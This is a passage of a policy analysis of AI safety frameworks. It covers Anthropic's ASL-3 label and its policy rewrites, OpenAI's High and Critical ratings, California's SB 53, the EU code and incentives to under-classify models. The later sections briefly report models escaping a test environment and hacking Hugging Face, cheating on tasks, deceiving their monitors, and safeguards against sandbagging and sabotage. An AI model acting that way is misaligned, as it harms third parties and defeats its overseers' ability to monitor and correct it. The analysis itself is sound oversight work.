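The evidence so far comes from people who chose to write or bet about AI policy. To learn what other readers infer, researchers could randomly assign journalists, legislative staff and business customers to read one of three descriptions of the same model. The first would call it "an ASL-3 model", the second would say the company released it "under the ASL-3 Standard", and the third would state the capability finding and the safeguards separately. Half of each group would also get the relevant page of the system card. Everyone would then answer the same questions, such as whether the company has found that the model can help a novice make a weapon, which protections cover it today, and whether some users can get answers that others can't.

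If the system cards are enough, people who received the page should do equally well whichever description they saw first. If those who started with "an ASL-3 model" still make more mistakes, the label is misleading them in a way the card does not correct. The experiment should also include an invented model that has crossed the threshold but does not yet have its safeguards, since no model in the table provides that case. If many readers of the short label assume that this model is already protected, that would be a strong argument for separate names. If they ask whether the safeguards are ready, or say that they can't tell, the objection to the label is much weaker.

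An easier check would be to count how many news reports on Opus 4 described it as having reached ASL-3, how many described Anthropic as having activated the protections, and how many of each mentioned the company's doubts. That would show how often the mistake occurs, but not whether it changes what anyone does. A laboratory that buys access to Fable 5.1 will learn about the limits on biology the first time one of its requests is redirected, whatever the label led it to expect, but a legislator who believes that "ASL-3" means the protections are finished may never find out otherwise.

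## What a company claims when it says it meets a safety level

A company that says it "complies with ASL-3" is claiming that it has assessed the model's hazard, that it has specified the safeguards such a model needs, that those safeguards are in place, and that they work as well as its policy requires. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true, and an outsider would have to check each one differently.

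| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The company assessed the hazard | Test results for this model without its refusals, using the best prompting and tools available | The tests covered an older model, or the testers got too little out of it |
| It specified the safeguards | A dated text that lets an outsider tell what counts as enough | Readers disagree about whether the text requires a given safeguard |
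| The safeguards are in place | Records or audits for every copy of the model and every group of users | A control covers customers but not staff |
| The safeguards work as required | Results from people who tried to break them, compared with a stated standard | Attackers get through, and the standard doesn't settle whether that matters |

A safety assessment can already be out of date when a product is released. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher's article for the watchdog group The Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google first replied that its evaluations of Gemini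 3 Pro still applied, and later said it had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

Specifying a number doesn't prevent disputes either. xAI had a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

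In October 2024, Anthropic switched from prescribing ASL-3 controls to describing the outcomes required. Critics on a forum complained that the new standard had lost many specifics, while others replied that it was more exact about which attackers the company must stop and how it must check that it can. Both descriptions seem accurate. Outsiders can check a list of controls more easily than an outcome, but a company can implement every control on the list and still be vulnerable to theft.

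Anthropic planned to show that its security was in place through audits that included checks on a sample of its controls and tests by expert attackers. The findings were to go to management, so the public would learn only the conclusion. In the same forum discussion, an Anthropic employee doubted that any outside organisation could yet audit compliance with the whole policy. A member of METR replied that METR's capacity was limited, but that the companies' limited willingness to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

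### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic worded its promise about ASL-4 in three ways in version 1.0 of its policy. It would define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3", define ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained ASL-3 models, and, in the summary table, define both the capabilities and the warning-sign evaluations for ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

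Whether the promise had fallen due by that release depends on what "ASL-3 model" means, and so does what Anthropic had to deliver.

| Reading of the label | Was Opus 4 an ASL-3 model? | What "define ASL-4" would mean | Had Anthropic done it by May 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Unknown, since Anthropic had neither established nor ruled out the capability | Describe the next dangerous capabilities and the tests that warn of them | Capabilities yes, detailed warning tests no |
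| Requirement | Yes, because the policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that Anthropic could not clear | Describe the safeguards that the next threshold requires | Only in outline |
| Protection | Yes, from the day of release | Describe the same safeguards, as something to build | Only in outline |

On the hazard reading, Anthropic could say that the promise was not yet due and that it had kept half of it early. On the other two readings, the promise was due. The label's mixed meaning also lets each side choose the sense that suits its argument. A critic can use the protection sense for "reach ASL-3" and the hazard sense for "define ASL-4", and a defender can do the opposite.

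A parenthesis in the second wording helps to settle the date. In it, Anthropic explained that "before we first train ASL-3 models" meant before it continued training past the point where the ASL-3 evaluations were triggered. It had designed those evaluations to trigger while a model was still well short of the danger, so being unable to rule out the capability is close to the situation the parenthesis describes. If the 2023 text had still applied, it would probably have required the ASL-4 evaluations before Anthropic finished training Opus 4, even though nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

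Anthropic had ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4, so it had some way of deciding. But it had promised to define the tests in advance, and a company that chooses its tests after seeing the model can more easily choose ones the model will pass.

*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* makes the critics' case. Lovely accepted that companies should update their policies as they learn, but wanted them to distinguish clarifying a commitment from abandoning one. Anthropic's main page of past versions did not explicitly mention that it had dropped the promise, though a marked-up PDF linked from the page showed the change, as Lovely noted in a correction after publication. One reader thought even the correction was too harsh, because Anthropic had recorded the change in the policy's change log and replaced the old commitment with another.

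Anthropic replaced the old wording with a general commitment to re-evaluate all the capability thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. Its reason was that thresholds do not fall into neat levels, so there is no single "ASL-4" to define ahead of time. This is a fair objection to the old wording, but since Anthropic had already written down the thresholds, it could have kept the substance by promising to publish tests for the next threshold in each domain before a model reached the current one.

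In version 2.2, Anthropic also committed to describing the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reaches it. This allowed the company to finish a description just before needing it, rather than one safety level ahead as it had promised in 2023.

When asked whether a commitment means anything if a company can withdraw it, Anthropic's spokesperson denied that the policy could change at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely was not reassured, partly because the Trust appeared to be behind schedule in appointing its share of the board. The process makes hasty changes less likely, but it doesn't protect outsiders who relied on the old text, because everyone involved is part of Anthropic's own governance.

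Anthropic withdrew the rule shortly before it would have constrained the company, so releasing Opus 4 didn't break a rule that was in force at the time. That difference may not matter much to people who had treated the promise as a reason to trust Anthropic.

### A definition or a warning line

A smaller dispute over Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, shows how much it matters whether a test result counts as crossing a threshold or as a warning that the threshold is near.

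Version 1.0 defined the self-replication threshold for ASL-3 as a "50% aggregate success rate" on the tasks in an appendix. In its evaluation report for Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic described a 50% success rate on five tasks as a "yellow line". A critic objected that the company had turned a definition into a warning. If a model that succeeds on half of the tasks is ASL-3 by definition, the company cannot decide that it isn't.

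An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that the difference was only in terminology. Staff called the dangerous capability the "red line" and the score beyond which they could no longer rule it out the "yellow line". They deliberately set the yellow line lower and intended the stronger safeguards to start there. He conceded that the terms were confusing.

A third participant then reread the text and found that Anthropic had called the five tasks examples and placeholders, which it expected to change substantially. The definition therefore covered a broader type of task, steps towards self-replication that an expert could complete in two to eight hours, while the report's yellow line covered only those five. On this reading, Anthropic had not relabelled its threshold. It had either used a poor warning test or privately concluded, without saying so in the report, that the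 five tasks were too easy to represent the broader type. The critic accepted the correction and withdrew the accusation wherever he had made it publicly.

The critic's mistake was understandable, because Anthropic had used the word "defined" in one place and "placeholders" in another. The company later said it had updated the tasks and that readers could have taken the old policy to require a formal amendment first. It considered the new tests better measures of the same ability.

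The choice of reading made no difference for Claude 3 Opus, which was far from the line either way. It would have mattered for a model that scored 55 percent. If the score was a definition, the company would have had to call that model ASL-3. If the score was a warning, the company could have said only that it could not rule the capability out, and gone on to harder tests. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic openly chose the warning sense, describing the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks as a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, the company would test for the full research threshold and aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so.

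The discussion also revealed a problem with the assessment. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but said the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. The employee said, more precisely, that the tests had substantially underestimated the models, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better tests would not have changed the result. This account supports the company's conclusion about the hazard but weakens its claim to have measured the hazard properly. For a model close to a threshold, the same shortcoming could have led to the wrong safeguards.

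### When the name stays and the standard changes

Anthropic has used "ASL-3" for a security standard since 2023, but the attackers the standard covers have changed. Version 1.0 required that non-state attackers be unlikely to steal the model weights and that even states be unable to steal them without significant expense. The October 2024 version excluded states that specifically target the company. In a footnote to that version, Anthropic promised robust controls against most insider risk but excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

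On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2, Anthropic amended the footnote to exclude insiders who are either sophisticated or state-compromised. Previously, an employee had to be both highly sophisticated and working for a state to fall outside the standard. The company described the amendment, the only substantive change in that version, as a minor revision. Eight days later, Anthropic activated the standard for Opus 4.

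Anthropic says it leaves some attackers out because the model would add little to the harm they can already do. That reasoning applies well to a state weapons programme, which has its own experts, and to an employee controlled by a state, because the state would end up with the weights. It applies much less well to a skilled employee acting alone, who could sell or publish the weights. The people who then used them might be the novices the CBRN-3 threshold is about.

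There are better arguments for the change. Employees who legitimately work on the systems that hold the weights are among the hardest attackers to stop, and a company that promised to stop all of them probably couldn't keep that promise. It may be more honest to set a standard the company can meet than to keep a stricter one and fall short. Anthropic had also said in October 2024 that it would strengthen its insider protections as part of preparing for ASL-4.

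But the public documents don't show whether Anthropic could have met the earlier wording on 22 May. If it could, the amendment made little practical difference, but if it couldn't, it met ASL-3 partly by changing what ASL-3 required. In either case, the company's claims that its safeguards are in place and work may be accurate, because it measures them against the text in force.

Anthropic published the amendment with a marked-up comparison, so anyone who looked could see what had changed. But a customer who read about ASL-3 security in 2024 and heard a year later that it was active would have had no reason to look. If the company gave the version number, as in "the ASL-3 security standard of version 2.2", readers would at least know that other versions exist.

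### What "High" required of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI launched a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch that the company treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful and wrote that it was the first model that "hits 'high'", Fortune (2026) reported.

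The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without all the safeguards its rating required. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the missing safeguards were those meant to stop a misaligned model from deceiving its overseers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities.

OpenAI replied that its framework didn't require these safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It promised to make the condition more explicit in future versions of the framework.

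The two sides disagree about a short text in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in a table that lists the risks of each capability in one column and the safeguards in another. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment that meets the High standard "for large-scale internal deployment", and states no further condition. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear only in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities could get around the company's technical controls and so undermine its handling of every other risk.

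OpenAI's reading is possible. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and misalignment safeguards address only one risk in that row, the one that depends on autonomy. A second table, on capabilities that OpenAI is still studying, calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High in any category. But that entry is in the row for long-range autonomy, so a reader could take it to apply only to models with that ability.

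Still, the plain reading favours the critics. The row lists a safeguard for large-scale use inside the company, and a reader can escape that requirement only by adding a condition from another column. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler came to the same view. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

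Even on OpenAI's reading, the exemption rests on a finding that the model lacks long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks at a computer's command line, together with the judgment of its experts. The evidence in the system card points both ways:

- A security firm, Irregular, ran the model on a set of realistic multi-stage attacks, and it solved none of them.
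- OpenAI's own simulated attacks suggested to the company "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the model completed 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of work.

OpenAI acted as if the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but it treated the model as lacking autonomy even though it could not measure autonomy well. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have been required under either reading of the framework.

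OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model and saw signs that the model had little tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring checks behaviour after the fact, and OpenAI wrote that it would not prevent harm in the way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal use. OpenAI therefore could not have claimed that the misalignment safeguards were in place, and it did not. Its defence depended entirely on whether the framework had specified those safeguards for this model.

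For safeguards against misuse, OpenAI made all four claims and published more evidence than most developers do on whether the safeguards work. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which get forbidden answers to many different requests, and found six complete ones. In a second campaign, they found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have blocked. In about ten hours, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a jailbreak that succeeded on 78 percent of a set of forbidden cyber requests when allowed up to 200 tries per request. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 78 percent of the harmful prompts and 89 percent of the harmful answers.

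OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was "sufficiently minimized", since jailbreaks take skill to find and the company can ban people who use them. That may be right, but outsiders couldn't use the framework to show that it was wrong, because the High standard for misuse requires only that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, objects that this phrase could fit any level of danger. A developer can therefore claim compliance in the same document that reports six jailbreaks.

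### What California law adds

Before January 2026, a company that made an inaccurate claim about its safety framework risked only its reputation. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, changed this. Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses its capability thresholds and how it applies safeguards based on the results. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its justification for the change.

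The same section forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about its compliance with its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

The law thus attaches consequences to a developer's claims that its safeguards are in place and work as required, but lets the developer specify those safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said the duty is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicate honestly about it. If SB 53 had covered Anthropic's policy in 2025, the company could still have dropped its promise about ASL-4, but it would have had to publish its reasons. The policy analyst Dean Ball considers this freedom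 a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good standards.

In the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, the good-faith exemption would protect OpenAI against the charge of misleading the public if its reading of the framework's unclear text was sincere and reasonable. The exemption would not cover the separate charge of failing to follow the framework, and a court would have to decide what the framework required. OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance. The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating.

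Developers can also choose which document the law applies to. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to serve as that document. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. If that is right, a statement that a Claude model has ASL-3 protections refers to a policy that Anthropic has no statutory duty to follow. The statement must still be truthful, because the rule against misleading claims also covers how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But an auditor who checked Anthropic's compliance with the legal document would learn little about ASL-3.

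OpenAI also has two documents, and The Midas Project based another complaint on this in September. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), citing Fortune, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, provides for a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The group found no such tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had rated both models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no separate category for loss of control. OpenAI denies any violation and says the newer document explains how its existing practices meet regulatory requirements. Astra's "Critical" rating in cybersecurity therefore doesn't indicate its tier for loss of control, if OpenAI assigned one.

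California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* had reported that the incident fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, and news reports described the suit as based on older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company's conduct a public nuisance and a violation of the Unfair Competition Law, and he seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

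Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he contrasts them with models that cheated on tasks, deceived their monitors and attacked third parties. OpenAI responds that every major developer faces this problem and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case succeeds, a company could be liable for general assurances about safety even where no framework sets an exact standard.

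### What the European code asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety and security chapter comes closer than SB 53 to setting out what developers must specify.

Under Measure 4.1, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Like the promise that Anthropic dropped in March 2025, this obliges a developer to describe the next level of danger before reaching it. Under Measure 6.1, signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insider threats. A developer could probably still exclude the most sophisticated insiders, but only in a stated goal that takes account of what its models can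 do.

Under the code, signatories also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before they release it, with their assessment of the risk and their reasons for accepting it, while the public may see only a summary. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request. A developer that tells customers it "meets ASL-3" may therefore have to show European officials which safeguards it means, even if the customers never find out.

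## Whether linking the label to costly safeguards encourages under-classification

A company that rates its own model and pays for the safeguards the rating requires has a financial incentive to *under-classify* the model, meaning to place it in a lower hazard class than the evidence warrants. Nobody has shown that a frontier developer has done this on purpose, but several of Anthropic's decisions have gone in the direction this incentive favors.

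### The incentive in invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer has a model that may be over a threshold, and the stronger safeguards cost $50 million. The safeguards avert $1 billion of expected harm if the model is over the threshold and none if it is under. The developer bears 10 percent of any harm, through lawsuits and lost business, and other people bear the rest.

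Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold. The safeguards are worth *p* × $1 billion to society as a whole, which is more than they cost when *p* is above 5 percent. They are worth only *p* × $100 million to the developer, which is more than they cost when *p* is above 50 percent. If *p* is between 5 and 50 percent, the developer is better off with the lower class even though society is better off with the higher one.

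The label itself can widen this gap. Suppose announcing the higher class costs the developer another $20 million because some customers take it as a warning and leave. The developer's total cost rises to $70 million and its cutoff to 70 percent. Society's cutoff stays at 5 percent because most of those customers move to another company, so little is lost overall.

Most of the $50 million pays for building the safeguards, so extending them to the next model might cost only $5 million. If the label also no longer has a reputational cost by then, the developer's cutoff falls to 5 percent. In general the cutoff is (*C* + *R*) / (*s* × *H*), where *C* is the cost of the safeguards, *R* the reputational cost of the label, *s* the developer's share of the harm and *H* the harm averted.

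| Situation | Cost to the developer | Developer prefers the higher class above | Society prefers it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not yet built | $50m | 50% | 5% |
| Not yet built, and the label hurts sales | $70m | 70% | 5% |
| Already built, and the label hurts sales | $25m | 25% | 0.5% |
| Already built, and the label is harmless | $5m | 5% | 0.5% |

The motive to under-classify is strongest for the first model near a new threshold, because the company still has to build the safeguards. By this reasoning, Anthropic had the most to gain from a low rating on Claude Opus 4, but it gave the model ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

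The 10 percent share matters most and is the hardest figure to justify. A company whose staff care about preventing catastrophes will act as if its share were larger. Security also partly recoups its own cost, because a thief who takes a model's weights may take trade secrets too. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so its share shrinks as the harm grows. Small fines barely lower the cutoff. Suppose the developer always had to pay $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows per violation, when a model it had rated too low turned out to be over the threshold. Its cutoff would fall from 50 to 49.5 percent. Bringing it down to 5 percent would take a fine of $900 million.

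### What renaming and unlinking would change

Giving the hazard class a different name from the safeguards does not remove the motive to under-classify. If a "CBRN-3" classification still requires the company to spend $50 million on safeguards, the developer's cutoff is still 50 percent. Renaming can only change the reputational harm. A duller name might lower the cutoff from 70 to 50 percent, and a more alarming one would raise it.

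Cutting the link between the hazard class and the safeguards removes the motive to under-classify, but it also removes the duty to protect the model. Suppose that *p* is 30 percent. With the link in place, a self-interested developer rates the model low and leaves it unprotected. Without the link, the developer can admit the 30 percent without having to pay for safeguards, and can still leave the model unprotected because the safeguards are worth only $30 million to it. The public now has an honest rating and may use it to press for better safeguards. But if that pressure works, an honest rating again leads to costly safeguards, and part of the motive returns. Anthropic partly cut the link in version 3 of its policy, which separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

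Another option is to keep the link but have someone other than the developer rate the model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has proposed that government agencies or licensed outside organisations test frontier models. The developer would still want a low rating but could no longer assign one itself.

### Who has to prove what

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company rated its own models, but it had to treat a model as over a threshold unless staff could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

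Suppose again that *p* is 30 percent, but now because the tests were ambiguous. Under a rule that requires safeguards only when a model is probably over the threshold, the ambiguity saves the developer $50 million, so it has little reason to pay for better tests. If the developer must instead show that *p* is below 5 percent to avoid the safeguards, the same ambiguity costs it $50 million, and a good test that might clear the model is worth paying for. The second rule probably also reduces the damage to a company's reputation, since it can add protections without announcing that its model is dangerous.

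The weak point in this rule is the phrase "sufficiently far below", because Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided when the evidence met it. A developer that wants to avoid the cost of the safeguards could accept weak evidence that it has ruled out the danger, without denying any clear finding of danger. The signs of under-classification would therefore be dangers ruled out on weak evidence and thresholds that are raised.

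### What safeguards really cost

Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require 5 to 10 percent of staff. At a hypothetical company with 2,000 employees who each cost $500,000 a year, that would cost $50 million to $100 million annually. The extra cost of the standard is smaller, because any company with valuable secrets employs security staff anyway. Anthropic already had 5 to 10 percent of its staff working on security a year before it put ASL-3 into effect.

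Misuse classifiers use computing power and annoy some users. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its first constitutional classifiers, which follow a written list of allowed and forbidden content, needed 23.7 percent more computing power and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. About a year later, it reported a redesigned system that cut the classifiers' computing use roughly 40-fold and refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. For a service with a million requests a day, extra refusals would fall from about 3,800 to about 500. These averages probably understate the burden on biologists, whose harmless questions look most like dangerous ones. Still, as in the invented example, computing use and refusals both fell steeply once the first version existed.

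The greatest burden of safeguards may be the time and skilled staff they require. Mathur reports that when Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, it was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders. It had already moved dozens from the teams that train and run its models. The company also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. No single rating required all of this, so the episode shows how burdensome safeguards can be, but not that the burden distorts ratings.

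### The threshold that became a checkpoint

In October 2024, Anthropic turned its self-replication threshold into a checkpoint that no longer triggered the ASL-3 standard. This was the first change that a sceptic might put down to cost, because Anthropic had not finished the ASL-3 measures and models were improving quickly at the long software tasks the threshold depended on.

Anthropic wrote that the original threshold was a stand-in because it had wanted "some threshold" while it developed a better sense of the threats. Later results make this explanation more believable. One of Anthropic's tests for the checkpoint consists of 45 hard software problems, and a model passes if it solves more than half of them on average. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, just short of the 22.5 it needed, according to Anthropic. By then ASL-3 security had been in force for nine months.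 Judged by that test, the change never let a model avoid safeguards. But Anthropic chose the test, its problems differ from the 2023 tasks, and Anthropic could not have known the result when it changed the rule.

### The finding on Claude Opus 4.6

The clearest case of ruling out a capability level on thin evidence is Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. The model had done too well on most of the automated tests for them to show that it was below the threshold. In one test, using an experimental setup, it made a piece of low-level code 427 times faster. Anthropic had estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The company called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

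The survey question was whether, with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that each had either been judging an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 out of 16.

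METR examined the survey when it assessed Anthropic's first Risk Report, which relied on the same evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several features that could have pushed answers down:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent.
- The title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to decide about ASL-4.
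- A table containing the main question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
- Only people whose answers implied more risk got a follow-up message.

The first of these matters most, because a respondent who thought the chance was 2 percent would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 40 percent. In the invented example, society would want safeguards at 40 percent but not at 2 percent. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people enter any figure.

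METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question in the follow-up, so it thought the phrase "none of the participants" was inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. It saw no sign that the follow-ups had strongly pressured anyone, though it had only summaries of them. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible report that the model was automating a risky field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the review was published without redactions.

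Anthropic therefore seems to have reached the right answer by a weak method. Mowshowitz came to much the same view in *Claude Opus 4.6*, writing that ASL-3 was correct but that "the system for that has broken down". He added that every other company's system was worse.

Anthropic would have saved little money by giving Opus 4.6 a low rating, because the model already had ASL-3 security and the company had promised to write a report on misalignment risk whatever it found. The main thing Anthropic could still avoid was announcing a higher rating, so the promise was a sensible way to protect the decision from the incentive to under-classify. In the report, Anthropic put the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible".

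One change to a biology test in the same system card is harder to assess. PhD-level experts, some of them with the model's help, wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted the critical errors out of a possible 18, with fewer errors meaning that the model helped more. Anthropic used to treat an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning sign, but after further analysis and advice from experts it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger. Anthropic published both thresholds, so readers can check that Opus 4.6 would have passed under either one, since groups using it averaged 6.6 errors. Groups using Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, only about one error above the old threshold, though they had four days and the Opus 4.6 groups had three.

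### Three rewrites in four months

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 finding, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the AI R&D-4 threshold with a higher threshold for automated research and a separate one for misaligned AI. The requirement to explain the risk of sabotage moved to the misaligned AI threshold. Anthropic revised its thresholds three more times between April and July 2026.

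| Version | What changed | Effect on the threshold | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (April) | "Doubling" refers to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity | Harder to cross than on the other reading | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.3 (May) | For novel weapons, the model must replace scarce, world-leading experts through the whole process | At least as hard to cross | The new text tracks the threat better |
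| 3.4 (July) | AI must speed up the trend in progress, not just make up for a slowdown | Harder to cross | The threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration |

Readers of the February text could not tell whether the threshold referred to staff productivity or to overall progress in AI capabilities. If it referred to productivity, it might already have been met, because the median estimate in the February staff survey was that Opus 4.6 had doubled productivity. Anthropic clarified the wording in version 3.1 and explained that it had always meant overall progress. That reading makes sense, because doubling the work that goes into research doesn't necessarily double the results, and people tend to be poor judges of how much AI helps them.

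Anthropic made its case for version 3.3 in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, one of the first models it assessed under the new text. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company policies, quotes Anthropic as calling the change a clarification. Anthropic argued that its earlier reasons for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. This is probably true, but it only shows that the new threshold is at least as high as the old one. It doesn't show whether a model could be above the old threshold and below the new one, which is what a sceptic would want to know.

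Anthropic measures progress as a yearly multiple, so doubling a rate of 9-fold a year means reaching 81-fold, or two years of progress in one. Suppose progress has been running at 9-fold a year and would now slow to 3-fold without AI tools. If the tools keep it at 9-fold, they double the pace compared with a world without them, because two years at 3-fold also give 9-fold. Under version 3.4 this doesn't count as a doubling, because the pace is no faster than before.

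Anthropic's reason is that people have grounds to expect a steady trend to continue, while the threshold is supposed to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic's reasoning is fair, but it means a company could depend heavily on AI for its research and stay below the threshold, unless AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost.

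The strongest evidence against a cynical reading is that Anthropic declared this threshold crossed in November. Zinner describes an earlier amendment to its share-offering document, which had said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic could have used the stricter wording to delay the declaration until after the offering. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish report that relays Financial Times coverage, says that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, responded to the announcement by attacking the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

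Declaring the threshold crossed was easier for the company than it looks, for two reasons. A company selling shares can face lawsuits if it hides a serious risk from investors, so staying silent also carried a legal risk. The company had also already adopted version 3, which attached few duties to the finding. Under version 2.2, a finding of dramatically faster AI progress would have required at least ASL-4 security, which has to withstand theft by states and was the most expensive requirement the finding would have triggered.

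### Developers that rated their models high

OpenAI has also given its models high ratings when it could have argued for lower ones. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. It did so despite having, by its own account, no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it took the same approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, treating it as High in cybersecurity.

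GPT-6 Astra is the most expensive example of a company choosing the higher rating. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. It rated the model Critical in its September post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI restricted Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, though many security firms would have paid for them, whereas a company that only wanted to save money would have chosen the lower rating, High.

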